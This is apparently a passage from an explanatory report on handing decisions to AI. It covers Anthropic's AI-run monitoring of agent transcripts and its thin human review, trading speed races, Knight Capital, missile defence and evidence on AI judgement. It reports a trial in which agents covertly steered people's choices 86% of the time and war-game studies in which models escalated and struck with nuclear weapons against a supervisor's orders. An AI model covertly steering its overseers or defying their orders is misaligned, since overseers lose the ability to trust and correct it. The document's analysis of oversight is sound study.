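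By this definition, the 26% is work with a human in the loop, at least formally. The figure is also rough. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 research tasks from internal records and messages and grouped them into categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the level of automation. If Claude tends to overrate its own part in the work, both models may have done so here. That would distort the measured level of automation more than the trend, as long as Anthropic graded February and August the same way.

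AI systems also do most of the review. Anthropic's monitoring systems flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week. AI systems then filter and summarise these, and people read about 50, according to the company's August 2026 risk report, which Pistillo and colleagues cite. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, so the agents must produce 50 to 100 million a week, and safety staff read about one in every one to two million.

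Fifty cases may be enough if they are the right ones. The figure also leaves out the engineers who look at agents' results as part of their own work, and it covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform. But the company depends on its AI monitors to choose the cases, and nobody has published a test of whether the human reviewers catch what they should. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not extensively evaluated its human review or the AI summaries that reviewers rely on. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws in the agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the staff, much as Yin and colleagues suggested for loan officers.

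They also point out that human review can't expand quickly in an emergency. If an incident produced 5,000 serious flags and people continued to read 50 a week, clearing them would take almost two years. Staff would surely work faster in a crisis, but the company would also be tempted to let more AI systems resolve the flags.

People have kept most control over decisions. Pistillo and colleagues write in their summary that companies increasingly hand off safety assessments and deployment decisions, but the evidence they cite does not fully support this. At both Anthropic and OpenAI, people still set the broad direction of research and make the final go/no-go decisions, such as whether to release a model. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and a person's only meaningful role was to choose the direction.

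Final approval could become a formality, as it did for Aghion and Tirole's uninformed principal. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial in which researchers secretly assigned AI agents an option to favour, and the people working with the agents chose that option 86% of the time. They give no figure for how often people would have chosen it without the agent, so the size of the effect is unclear. Anthropic has said it may require human approval for certain decisions but has not said which ones. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to publish a list of the decisions that require human approval and to test whether the people who approve them reject bad proposals.

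The companies expect to go further. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated a more than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

### Amdahl's law

As AI takes over more of a project, the remaining human work holds it back more. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl described this effect in 1967 for computers that divide a job among several processors. If people do a share h of the work and AI does the rest k times as fast as before, the whole project speeds up by

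1 ÷ (h + (1 − h)/k)

Even if AI finishes its part instantly, the speed-up can't exceed 1/h.

| Share of the work that people still do | AI is 10 times as fast | AI is 100 times as fast | AI is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

Suppose a research project used to take 100 days, including 10 days of human checks and decisions. When people did everything, cutting those 10 days to 5 would have shortened the project by 5%. Once AI does the other 90 days' work almost instantly, the same cut shortens the project by about half, from 10 days to 5. Skipping checks has become much more valuable, even though they are as quick and useful as before. In a close race, the company therefore has the strongest incentive to remove people when they are doing only the last 10% of the work, which is likely to include the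 most important decisions.

This adds to the contracting paradox, in which keeping a reviewer alert costs more as the AI gets better. By Amdahl's law, waiting for the reviewer also takes up a larger share of the total time as the AI gets faster.

In an October 2026 study of its own workforce, which Pistillo and colleagues quote, Anthropic reported that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time idle until a person responds. If nobody had to respond, a typical session would finish in about a fifth of the time. The company's research would speed up by much less, because an engineer who keeps one session waiting is often busy with another. An idle session also costs far less than an idle engineer or an idle cluster of chips.

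Computing power also limits how much AI can speed up research. If 20% of a project's original time goes to running experiments on computers that AI can't make any faster, the project can speed up at most fivefold, even with no people involved. A company might then gain very little by removing the last reviewer. Pistillo and colleagues quote a researcher's estimate that a company with all the world's most brilliant people but a hundredth of the computing power would probably make less progress than the industry does today.

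The gains from AI have been much smaller than the amount of code it writes might suggest. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer produced eight times as much code per day as two years earlier, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The evaluation group METR studied the effect on research as a whole. According to Globaia's summary, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though METR would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

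Outsiders can't check this estimate properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. But a doubling would fit Amdahl's law if AI had made about half the work almost instant and left the rest unchanged. A post on Redwood Research's blog gives another reason why progress might lag behind code output. Even if AI writes 90% of a company's code, engineers might be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code that has little value.

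### Trying to slow the race

A company that wants to slow down alone faces the problem described in the race models. After Anthropic changed its safety policy, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training models while competitors pressed ahead, Fortune (2026) reported. Under the new policy, Anthropic promised to match rivals' safety efforts and was much less constrained by its own rules.

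In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) thinks competition can also favour safety. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies then became more interested in the practices. If safety attracts good researchers, it makes a company stronger in the race, and the models' assumption that it is purely a handicap is wrong. The evidence for this "Race to the Top" is Amodei's own account, and he also accepts that commercial pressure to cut corners is "very real".

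The November 2026 essay opposes a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, but calls for laws to slow development. One proposal addresses the incentive to let AI build AI. When a company develops a much more capable model, it would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. Even if AI could do all the research instantly, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations of models a year. A month-long human review would also add no delay, because it could take place during the three-month wait.

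Anthropic took two steps on its own. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (how well the model's behaviour fits its developers' intentions). It also committed to a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much time these measures would gain.

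| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, throughout the period of rapid progress | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These are medians from wide ranges. The six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland suspects this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

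Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. But if Lifland's estimate is right, the company gave up much less than six weeks of its lead. The delay would then be easier for rivals to copy but do less for safety. The 14-day wait has more effect because it applies to every new model and slows the process by which one model speeds up the development of the next.

Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take years of slower development, which would require an agreement with China because the American lead is too short. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Others doubt Anthropic's motives. The company made an earlier call for a pause days after confidentially filing to go public, and sceptics saw the call as business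 strategy, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*.

The Chicago model suggests that self-interest and sincerity are compatible here. A firm may support rules for the whole industry because they let it spend more on safety without falling behind. A firm can even gain by committing to go slower, if its rivals believe it and slow down in response. But the rivals must be able to check that it is keeping its commitment. Pistillo and colleagues note that METR had planned to verify how much computing power Anthropic devoted to safety, but this check was dropped partway through the assessment.

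Greater openness could also lead companies to take more risks. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams take more risks when they learn how close their rivals are. Companies could instead show rivals how well they supervise their agents without revealing how capable their unreleased models are. Pistillo and colleagues suggest confidential reports to the government as one option, which would keep both kinds of information from competitors.

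Competition law may prevent a voluntary agreement, because it generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they sell. A promise by rivals to release better products more slowly can look to customers much like a promise to keep prices high, since both reduce what customers get. A court can't easily tell whether the companies are protecting the public or themselves. A waiting period set by law would avoid this problem, because the companies wouldn't need to agree with each other.

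## Speed in trading and war

In share trading or missile defence, a decision that comes a few seconds late may be worth nothing. Institutions in these fields sometimes hand decisions to software even when people would decide as well or better, because people take too long. A month of human review also slows an AI company down, but the company can still use the result.

### What a delay costs

Suppose an opportunity is worth V at first and loses half its value in every period of length h. After a delay of t, it is worth

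V × 2^(−t/h)

A five-minute human check then has very different costs, depending on h.

| Time in which the opportunity loses half its value | Share of the value lost during a five-minute check |
|---|---|
| One day | 0.2% |
| One hour | 5.6% |
| Ten minutes | 29% |
| One minute | 97% |

The check may still be worthwhile if it improves the decision. Suppose the software chooses correctly 90% of the time, a wrong choice is worth nothing, and the person never makes a mistake. Waiting for the person is then worthwhile only if the delay loses less than 10% of the value, so the check must take less than about 15% of the time the value takes to halve. The person has more than three and a half hours if the value halves every day, but only nine seconds if it halves every minute.

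Rivals can shorten the time available for a decision. If two trading firms keep spotting the same €100 opportunities, and a person at each firm takes ten seconds to approve each trade, each firm will get there first half the time and earn an average of €50 per opportunity. If one firm dropped the approval, it would always beat the other, but its unchecked mistakes would cost an average of €20 per trade.

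| Average earnings per opportunity | Rival keeps approval | Rival drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps approval | €50 | €0 |
| Firm drops approval | €80 | €40 |

Dropping the approval is a dominant strategy, so both firms drop it and end up with €40 instead of €50. The approvers are as good as before, and could still save €20 on every trade if the firms waited for them.

Firms may remove people from decisions in stages. If the time allowed for approval shrinks from ten minutes to ten seconds, the approver can no longer study the case and can do little more than glance at it and agree. Once rivals act faster than a person can click a button, requiring approval holds the firm back, so it has a reason to let the system act while the approver only watches.

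### The race to trade on stale prices

Stock exchanges have gone furthest in this direction. High-frequency trading firms use computers that buy and sell within tiny fractions of a second, and some of these firms earn money by constantly offering both to buy and to sell the same share at slightly different prices. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blamed the race for speed on the way exchanges handle such offers. It works like this:

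1. A trading firm offers to sell 100 shares at £10.01 each.
2. Prices jump on another market, and every trading computer can work out that the shares are now worth £10.05. The offer at £10.01 has become stale.
3. The firm sends a message to cancel its offer. Nine rivals send messages to buy the shares.
4. The exchange deals with messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If a rival's message comes first, that rival gains £4 and the firm loses £4.

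If all ten computers receive the news at the same time and are equally fast, the firm cancels in time only once in ten attempts. To cover its losses, it widens the gap between its buying and selling prices, which makes trading more expensive for other investors. Each firm can gain by becoming slightly faster, so firms spend money on microwave links, undersea cables and computers next to the exchange, though none of them wins more often if they all speed up equally.

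Ordinary market records leave out the messages that arrived too late, so they don't show these races. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used the full record of messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, about 2.2 billion of them over 43 days in 2015. It counted a race when at least two traders went for the same share at the same price, some succeeded and some failed, and their messages arrived too close together for the second trader to be reacting to the first.

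The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner beat the first loser by an average of 79 millionths of a second, and the most common margin was between 5 and 10 millionths. Together, a typical share's races lasted 0.043 seconds a day but accounted for about 22% of trading by value.

Six firms won 82% of the races and also accounted for most of the losses. An average race was worth only about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues estimated that such races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion under different assumptions. This amounts to a tax of about £5 on a £100,000 trade, which large investors would notice but ordinary savers hardly would.

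The data are more than ten years old and come from one exchange, so the worldwide figure depends on other markets resembling London's. Aquilina and colleagues also note that trading became cheaper overall when computers replaced people on the trading floor. Investors therefore gained from the original switch to computers, but they gained little when firms later cut their reaction times from thousandths of a second to millionths.

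### Knight Capital

Nobody can approve a trade in 79 millionths of a second, but people can control a trading program by setting limits before it starts. Such limits failed on 1 August 2012 at Knight Capital, a company that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US market regulator, the SEC, reconstructs the events.

A Knight technician had missed one of eight servers when installing new software. That server still held an old program that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the switch that had once turned the old program on. In 2005 Knight had also moved the function that stopped the old program once it had traded enough shares, and had not retested the program.

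When the market opened, the eighth server began to fill 212 customer orders and did not stop. In about 45 minutes it made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight found itself with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions. (Sotala gives a figure of $440 million.)

Knight had people overseeing its automated trading. Its computers sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning the fault before the market opened, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Senior staff then saw a large position build up in one account. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's $2 million limit, fell behind when trading was heavy, and could not stop the orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so only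 an automatic stop could have enforced the limit.

Sotala takes the Knight case as a sign that some companies will accept the risk of putting their business under autonomous AI control if the possible profit is large enough. The case is weak evidence for this, because Knight's software followed fixed rules and its managers had failed to require a second technician to check the installation, which would have cost very little. The SEC did not find that they had foreseen a loss of this size and accepted it.

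Knight is better evidence that a firm can be careless even when it bears the losses. Robodebt and MiDAS mostly harmed other people, but Knight's error nearly bankrupted the company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Knight's parent company merged with another trading firm within a year. The industry did not slow down, though, and the London races that Aquilina and colleagues measured took place three years after the failure.

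### Taking away the reward for speed

An exchange can weaken the incentive by running frequent batch auctions, which Budish and colleagues proposed. The exchange collects orders for a short time, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at a single price. In the earlier example, the firm would usually have time to cancel its offer at £10.01 before the auction. If it didn't, its nine rivals would have to outbid each other, which would push the price towards £10.05 and leave little profit for any of them.

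With an auction every tenth of a second, a trader who is 10 millionths of a second faster than everyone else benefits only if news arrives in the last 10 millionths of a second before an auction. That happens about one time in 10,000, so a slightly faster cable is hardly worth buying.

Batching also reduces the disadvantage of running safety checks. If a firm added an automatic check that took a thousandth of a second, its order would still reach the same auction 99% of the time. In the London data, the same delay would have made the winner lose every race, because the researchers counted only races won by half a thousandth of a second or less. In a letter to the US regulator of futures markets, Budish, Cramton and Shim argued that batching should make very brief market crashes less likely.

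Batch auctions would slow the race between computers, but they wouldn't return decisions to people, because a tenth of a second is still too short for a person to approve anything. The auctions also may not cut costs in every market. If some investors have private information, the firms that quote prices may be able to charge more in batch auctions, although a different auction design could prevent that. The fastest firms also have a strong reason to defend the present rules, because they earn a great deal of money under them.

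Trading halts give people time to think. American exchanges normally stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and they pause trading in individual shares after sharp price moves. A firm can't profit from speed during a halt, so it loses nothing by asking a person what has gone wrong. But price moves trigger these halts, and a firm can lose a lot of money without moving prices much. Of the 154 stocks Knight traded by mistake, the SEC listed only 37 as having moved by more than 10%.

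### Seconds to stop a missile

An exchange can make all its traders slow down at once, but no comparable authority can slow down opposing armed forces. Suppose a warship detects a missile 20 kilometres away, approaching at one kilometre a second, so that it will arrive in 20 seconds. If the ship's computer needs 5 seconds to identify and track the missile, and an interceptor needs 10 to reach it, the crew has 5 seconds to decide whether to fire. A missile that flies 25% faster arrives in 16 seconds and leaves the crew one second to decide.

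A 2012 Human Rights Watch report, cited by Sotala, found that operators of some missile and rocket defense systems had only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. That may be too little time for a meaningful decision.

If a crew is "in the loop" and must approve each shot, a moment of hesitation can let a missile through. A navy that expects fast missiles therefore has good reason to put its crews "on the loop" instead, where the system fires unless they stop it. Hesitation then becomes dangerous if the computer has mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile. The crew can still decide when to switch the system on and which area it may defend.

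Sotala points out that these defences are better described as automatic than autonomous, because they carry out preprogrammed steps in a fairly predictable setting. They show how little time a person may have to decide, but an armed force that trusts a computer to shoot down rockets may not trust one to choose targets in a city.

In another of Sotala's examples, some military robots try to locate hostile snipers and point them out to soldiers. If the soldiers have come to trust the robot, they are in effect carrying out its orders, and giving the robot its own gun would only remove the formality of a human pulling the trigger. The soldiers may have plenty of time to check the robot's targets but no longer see a reason to. People can then argue for removing the soldiers from the decision altogether because the robot would act faster without them.

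### Why neither side waits

Political scientists use the term "security dilemma" for a situation in which one country's attempts to protect itself make others less safe, so that they respond in kind. Automated weapons could create such a dilemma even between two countries that would both prefer to keep people in charge. The following payoffs to one country are invented for illustration:

| | Rival keeps people in the loop | Rival automates |
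|---|---|---|
| Country keeps people in the loop | 10 | −20 |
| Country automates | 8 | −5 |

If the country knew that its rival was keeping people in the loop, it would do so too, because automation brings a risk of accidents. But being slower than an automated enemy would be a disaster. If p is the chance that the rival has secretly automated, the country's expected payoff is 10 − 30p if it keeps people in the loop and 8 − 13p if it automates. It therefore automates once it puts p above about 12%, even if it thinks the rival is probably still keeping people in the loop.

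In the trading example, each firm wanted to drop its approvers whatever the other did. With drones, reliable inspection could solve the problem by bringing p close to zero. But inspectors would struggle to tell whether a drone needs human approval to fire, since it would look the same either way and its owner could change the setting with a software update.

Limits on military AI are harder to verify than limits on nuclear missiles. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked identical from outside. A treaty banned only the SS-20, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from the warheads. AI has no comparable physical signature. Fujimoto and Benz think that monitoring the computing power used for military AI might provide one, but they present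 this as a hypothesis for researchers to test.

They also conclude from the dilemma that each country might do best to insist that its enemies keep humans in control. Human control would slow an enemy down, which a general would normally welcome, and it would also reduce the risk that an automated system fires by mistake and starts a war that neither government wanted.

### Official policy and the UN talks

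The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve every shot. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive waives this review for supervised systems, such as missile defences, that protect crewed ships and bases from attacks that leave very little time to respond or arrive in large numbers.

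In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, China's government called for a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons but defined these narrowly. Such a weapon would have to be lethal, operate without human control throughout its task, be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that go beyond what people expect. A weapon with an off switch would not meet this definition, so China could support the ban and still develop weapons that choose their own targets.

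The United States and China have agreed on one limit. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement included no way to check whether either side was complying.

The American military also wants AI to speed up command, not just individual weapons. Its 2022 strategy for Joint All-Domain Command and Control, as Fujimoto and Benz describe it, has three parts: "sense", "make sense" and "act". AI's role is mainly in the second, analysing incoming information so that commanders can decide faster. One of the strategy's five priorities is to integrate nuclear command and communications into the same plans. This could affect what a president sees before deciding whether to launch, though it would not put AI in charge of a launch. The work may be moving more slowly than the strategy suggests, since in 2025 the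 US Government Accountability Office was still recommending that the Pentagon create a framework to measure its progress.

International rules are further off. In November 2026, members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. The United States largely preferred to let each country set its own controls under existing humanitarian law, according to Guardian reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026).

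A clear majority supported negotiating a binding agreement by 2028, but the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that at about two in the morning on the final night, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, after Russian objections, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared. The result may have no legal force. The talks will continue until 2028, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*.

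Løvold, who favours a treaty, concludes that its supporters will have to pursue it elsewhere. They could do so without Russia or the United States, and their example might make some weapons less acceptable. But a treaty that Russia had not signed would do little to reassure a country that automates because it fears Russia's weapons.

### Decisions that can wait

Few military and political decisions have to be made within seconds. Governments usually take days or months to decide whether to go to war, join an alliance or move troops. Even if the value of such a decision halved every day, a two-hour meeting would reduce it by less than 6%. A ship's crew may have to shoot down a missile at once, but their government can take longer to decide how to respond to whoever fired it.

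Countries can also give themselves more time to decide. Fujimoto and Benz recount how nuclear powers came to rely on a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after an attack. A country whose missile submarines would survive an attack does not have to launch at the first warning. Like a batch auction, this ability removes much of the reward for acting first, and a country can develop it without its enemy's agreement.

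The extra time can be extremely valuable when a warning is false. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer responsible for notifying the leadership, judged it a false alarm and did not follow procedure. He was right. The system had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missiles. One success does not show how often officers would judge correctly. But when a mistake could start a nuclear war, a human check can be worth the delay even if the warning system is almost never wrong.

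Commanders have their own reason to want control: they need to know when and where their weapons will fire, because a surprise could kill their own troops or ruin a plan. Language models have not behaved predictably in war games. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2024 study in which five models played national decision-makers. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear attacks. In a 2025 study of 12 newer models, better reasoning did not solve the problem, and there were nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's orders. Developers have since replaced these models, and simulated wars carry no real consequences, but a cautious commander would want strong evidence that newer systems behave differently.

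These objections apply less well when a slow decision follows a fast one. Two automated defence systems could start a clash in seconds and leave their governments a day to decide how to respond. Ships may already have sunk by then, and each government would have to persuade the other that its own system had made a mistake it could not fully explain.

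## The promise of better and unexpected solutions

The need for speed can lead an institution to delegate even when people would decide just as well. An institution with plenty of time might still delegate because it hopes an AI system will find something people would have missed. The argument for this has three steps:

1. AI systems can find solutions that people would not.
2. Because these solutions are unfamiliar, people cannot fully judge them.
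3. To benefit from them, an institution must therefore let the AI system decide.

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to commentators, and the program estimated that a human would have played it about one time in 10,000. A human supervisor with a veto might well have blocked the move, but AlphaGo played it and won the game.

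Mathematics provides newer evidence for the first step. Mathematicians had long asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. An OpenAI model found arrangements that do much better than a carefully rescaled grid. OpenAI explains that most experts had believed for decades that this was impossible.

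The second and third steps depend on how hard it is to tell whether a solution is good. Anyone who doubts AlphaGo's moves can count how many games it wins, but many institutional decisions have no comparable measure of success.

### Using a proof without trusting its source

An OpenAI model has proved a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which mathematicians use to study how fluids move. In rare cases the equations "blow up", giving a fluid infinite speed at some points, which is impossible in nature. According to Scientific American, OpenAI certified the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step against fixed logical rules, and this "all but guarantees" that the proof is correct. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means, but they don't have to trust the AI.

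People may accept such a proof well before they understand it. OpenAI sent one to Yuen, whose own paper it built on. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumed the proof was correct, partly because there was reportedly a Lean version, but expected to need time to digest it and called the accompanying reasoning "interesting but opaque". The second step of the argument therefore conflates understanding a solution with knowing that it works.

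Users can also check some ordinary calculations with little computation. Suppose a program multiplies two matrices (rectangular tables of numbers), A and B, and returns C. An engineer who distrusts the program can pick a random list x of zeros and ones and test whether A(Bx) equals Cx. A wrong answer passes one such test at most half the time, and passes 20 of them less than once in a million. For matrices with 10,000 rows, 20 tests take less than 1% of the work of multiplying A and B again by the schoolbook method.

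Even an unreliable AI is useful when its answers are easy to check. In July 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade, and put the cost of each at under $2,000. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noted that the company had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If 19 in 20 attempts failed, each solution would still cost no more than $40,000, and the failures would harm nobody because the checker would reject them.

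The third step fails here. If an AI finds a faster way to multiply matrices and proves that it always works, a company can build the method into its own software and never run the model again. The company benefits from the discovery without giving the AI authority over anything. Catalini and colleagues think easy checking also explains which AI products became popular first, since people can judge chat, images and short pieces of code in seconds.

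### A cooling system with a meter

Google gave an AI system direct control over the cooling in its data centres. According to the company's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018), the system reads thousands of sensors every five minutes, predicts how different settings would affect energy use, and chooses the best. A separate local system checks each choice against safety limits. Human operators supervise the system and can take back control at any time. The AI saved about 30% of the energy used for cooling, partly by taking advantage of winter weather to make the water colder than normal.

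No operator could have worked out in advance whether every setting was right, but the electricity meter gave a quick verdict on the system as a whole. A rough formula gives the number of days needed to compare two ways of running a data centre:

days needed under each method = 8 × (σ/d)²

Here σ is how much energy use typically varies from day to day, and d is the saving the test should detect. The 8 comes from requiring the saving to be twice its standard error, a common statistical standard. If energy use varies by 10% and the AI saves 12%, six days with the AI and six without are enough.

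An earlier version of the AI had only made recommendations. The operators found these useful but too laborious to carry out by hand, so they asked for automatic control. Google therefore delegated mainly to save effort, not because the AI's ideas were beyond the operators.

*AlphaEvolve*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, describes an AI system that found a better rule for assigning Google's computing jobs to machines. The system wrote the rule as a short piece of ordinary code, which recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Google preferred the rule to a neural network partly because engineers could read it, debug it and predict what it would do. People decided to adopt the rule, and it now determines which machines run which jobs each day.

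A meter protects only against problems it measures. A cooling system might save electricity by wearing out the pumps, and the repair bill might not arrive for three years. Catalini and colleagues use the term "counterfeit utility" for output that scores well on what an institution measures but fails to achieve what the institution wanted.

### A policy that people voted for

Policies are much harder to judge. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) tested whether an AI could design a rule for sharing money that people would prefer to the usual ones.

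In each round of their online game, four players received coins and chose how many to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule then divided it among the players. Suppose one player starts with 10 coins and contributes 5, while the other three start with 2 coins and contribute both. Their 11 coins grow to 17.6. Three standard rules would divide them as follows:

| Rule | Richer player gets | Each poorer player gets |
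|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Shares in proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Shares in proportion to the fraction of one's own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The researchers first recorded people playing and trained neural networks to imitate how they played and voted. A second AI then tried many ways of dividing the fund among these simulated players and learned which won the most votes. Finally, new groups of real people played under both the AI's rule and one of the standard rules, and voted on which to keep.

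The AI's rule won a majority of votes against each of the three. It was closest to the third rule in the table, but it gave players very little unless they contributed roughly half of what they had. In a further test, players preferred it to human referees who tried to win their votes.

This experiment is good evidence that an AI can design a rule that people like and had not thought of, at least in a four-player game that lasts a few minutes. It is much weaker evidence about taxes, because real taxpayers can hire accountants, move abroad or change careers, and may do so only years after a reform. The experiment also had an agreed measure of success, the majority vote. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a majority could use such a system to exploit a minority, and say they are not proposing government by AI.

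Suppose an AI designs a tax reform that would raise economic growth by 0.2 percentage points a year, in a country where growth typically varies by 2 points from year to year. By the same formula as for the data centre, detecting the difference would take 800 years with the reform and 800 years without it. If 50 regions ran the experiment separately, half of them with the reform, it would still take 32 years. Economists have cleverer methods, such as comparing people just above and below an income threshold, but these usually measure one effect of a policy rather than whether it was good overall.

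A government that can't wait has to decide whether to trust the proposal. If a good policy is worth V and a bad one costs L, adopting an unverified proposal is worthwhile on average when the chance that it is good exceeds

L/(V + L)

If a bad tax reform would do three times as much harm as a good one would do good, the government should want to be more than 75% sure that a reform is good before adopting it. A pilot scheme that cut the potential harm to a tenth would lower that threshold to about 23%.

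Parliament could still pass the AI's reform as an ordinary law and repeal it later, so the third step of the argument is wrong about formal authority. It is more convincing about real authority, because legislators who can't judge a proposal but know that the AI has a good record have little reason to vote it down, even though they can. They are in the position of Aghion and Tirole's uninformed principal.

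The argument for handing decisions to an AI system is strongest for plans that require constant adjustment. AlphaGo's 37th move helped it win partly because AlphaGo also chose all the later moves. A central bank that followed an AI's unusual first interest-rate recommendation and then returned to its normal methods might do worse than if it had used either approach throughout. Before giving the system any authority, the bank could still spend years comparing its recommendations and forecasts with what actually happened.

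### How good AI judgement is now

If an institution can't check individual decisions, it has to rely on evidence about the decision-maker. The evidence on AI judgement is mixed, and AI systems do best on tasks with a clear score.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments. They gave models and human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model or expert described an experiment, had a separate coding agent run it, and used the results to decide what to try next. The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and compared the models with the best expert attempt.

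The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, so it could typically reach the same score with less than half the computing time. This estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert.

These problems had a fast and reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, though with so few problems the drop could have been due to chance. Models were also worse than the strongest experts at telling a real improvement from random variation. The experts measured this variation at the start and ignored any gains smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real.

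To assess whether the models' solutions were new, an AI model compared 540 of the study's final submissions with existing research. Most either followed a known recipe or combined known parts, and none contained a major new component. The human experts' submissions didn't either. In this field, then, AI did better mainly by searching familiar ideas more efficiently.

Another experiment compared agents' attempts to discover a new method for training AI with a recent human invention that the models had not seen. Owen and Bye (2026) reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the agents' best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. They concluded that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D but will claim that it can.

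*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test that comes closer to ordinary research. Agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. According to R&D World, the agents had six days and a $3,000 budget for AI models. The sample was tiny, and the graders knew that an AI had done the work and may have preferred their own approach. The researchers who ran the test also acknowledge that they were already known for their position in the debate about AI improving itself.

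Forecasting tests judgement about politics and society, and AI has improved at it quickly. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that they trailed by 0.26 points in the summer of 2026, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie. Four of the ten professionals still did better than every individual bot.

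A good forecaster may not be a good decision-maker, because these forecasting questions have definite answers that arrive within months, while a government choosing between two tax reforms will see the results of only the one it picks. Better forecasts should still help, since choosing a policy involves predicting its effects.

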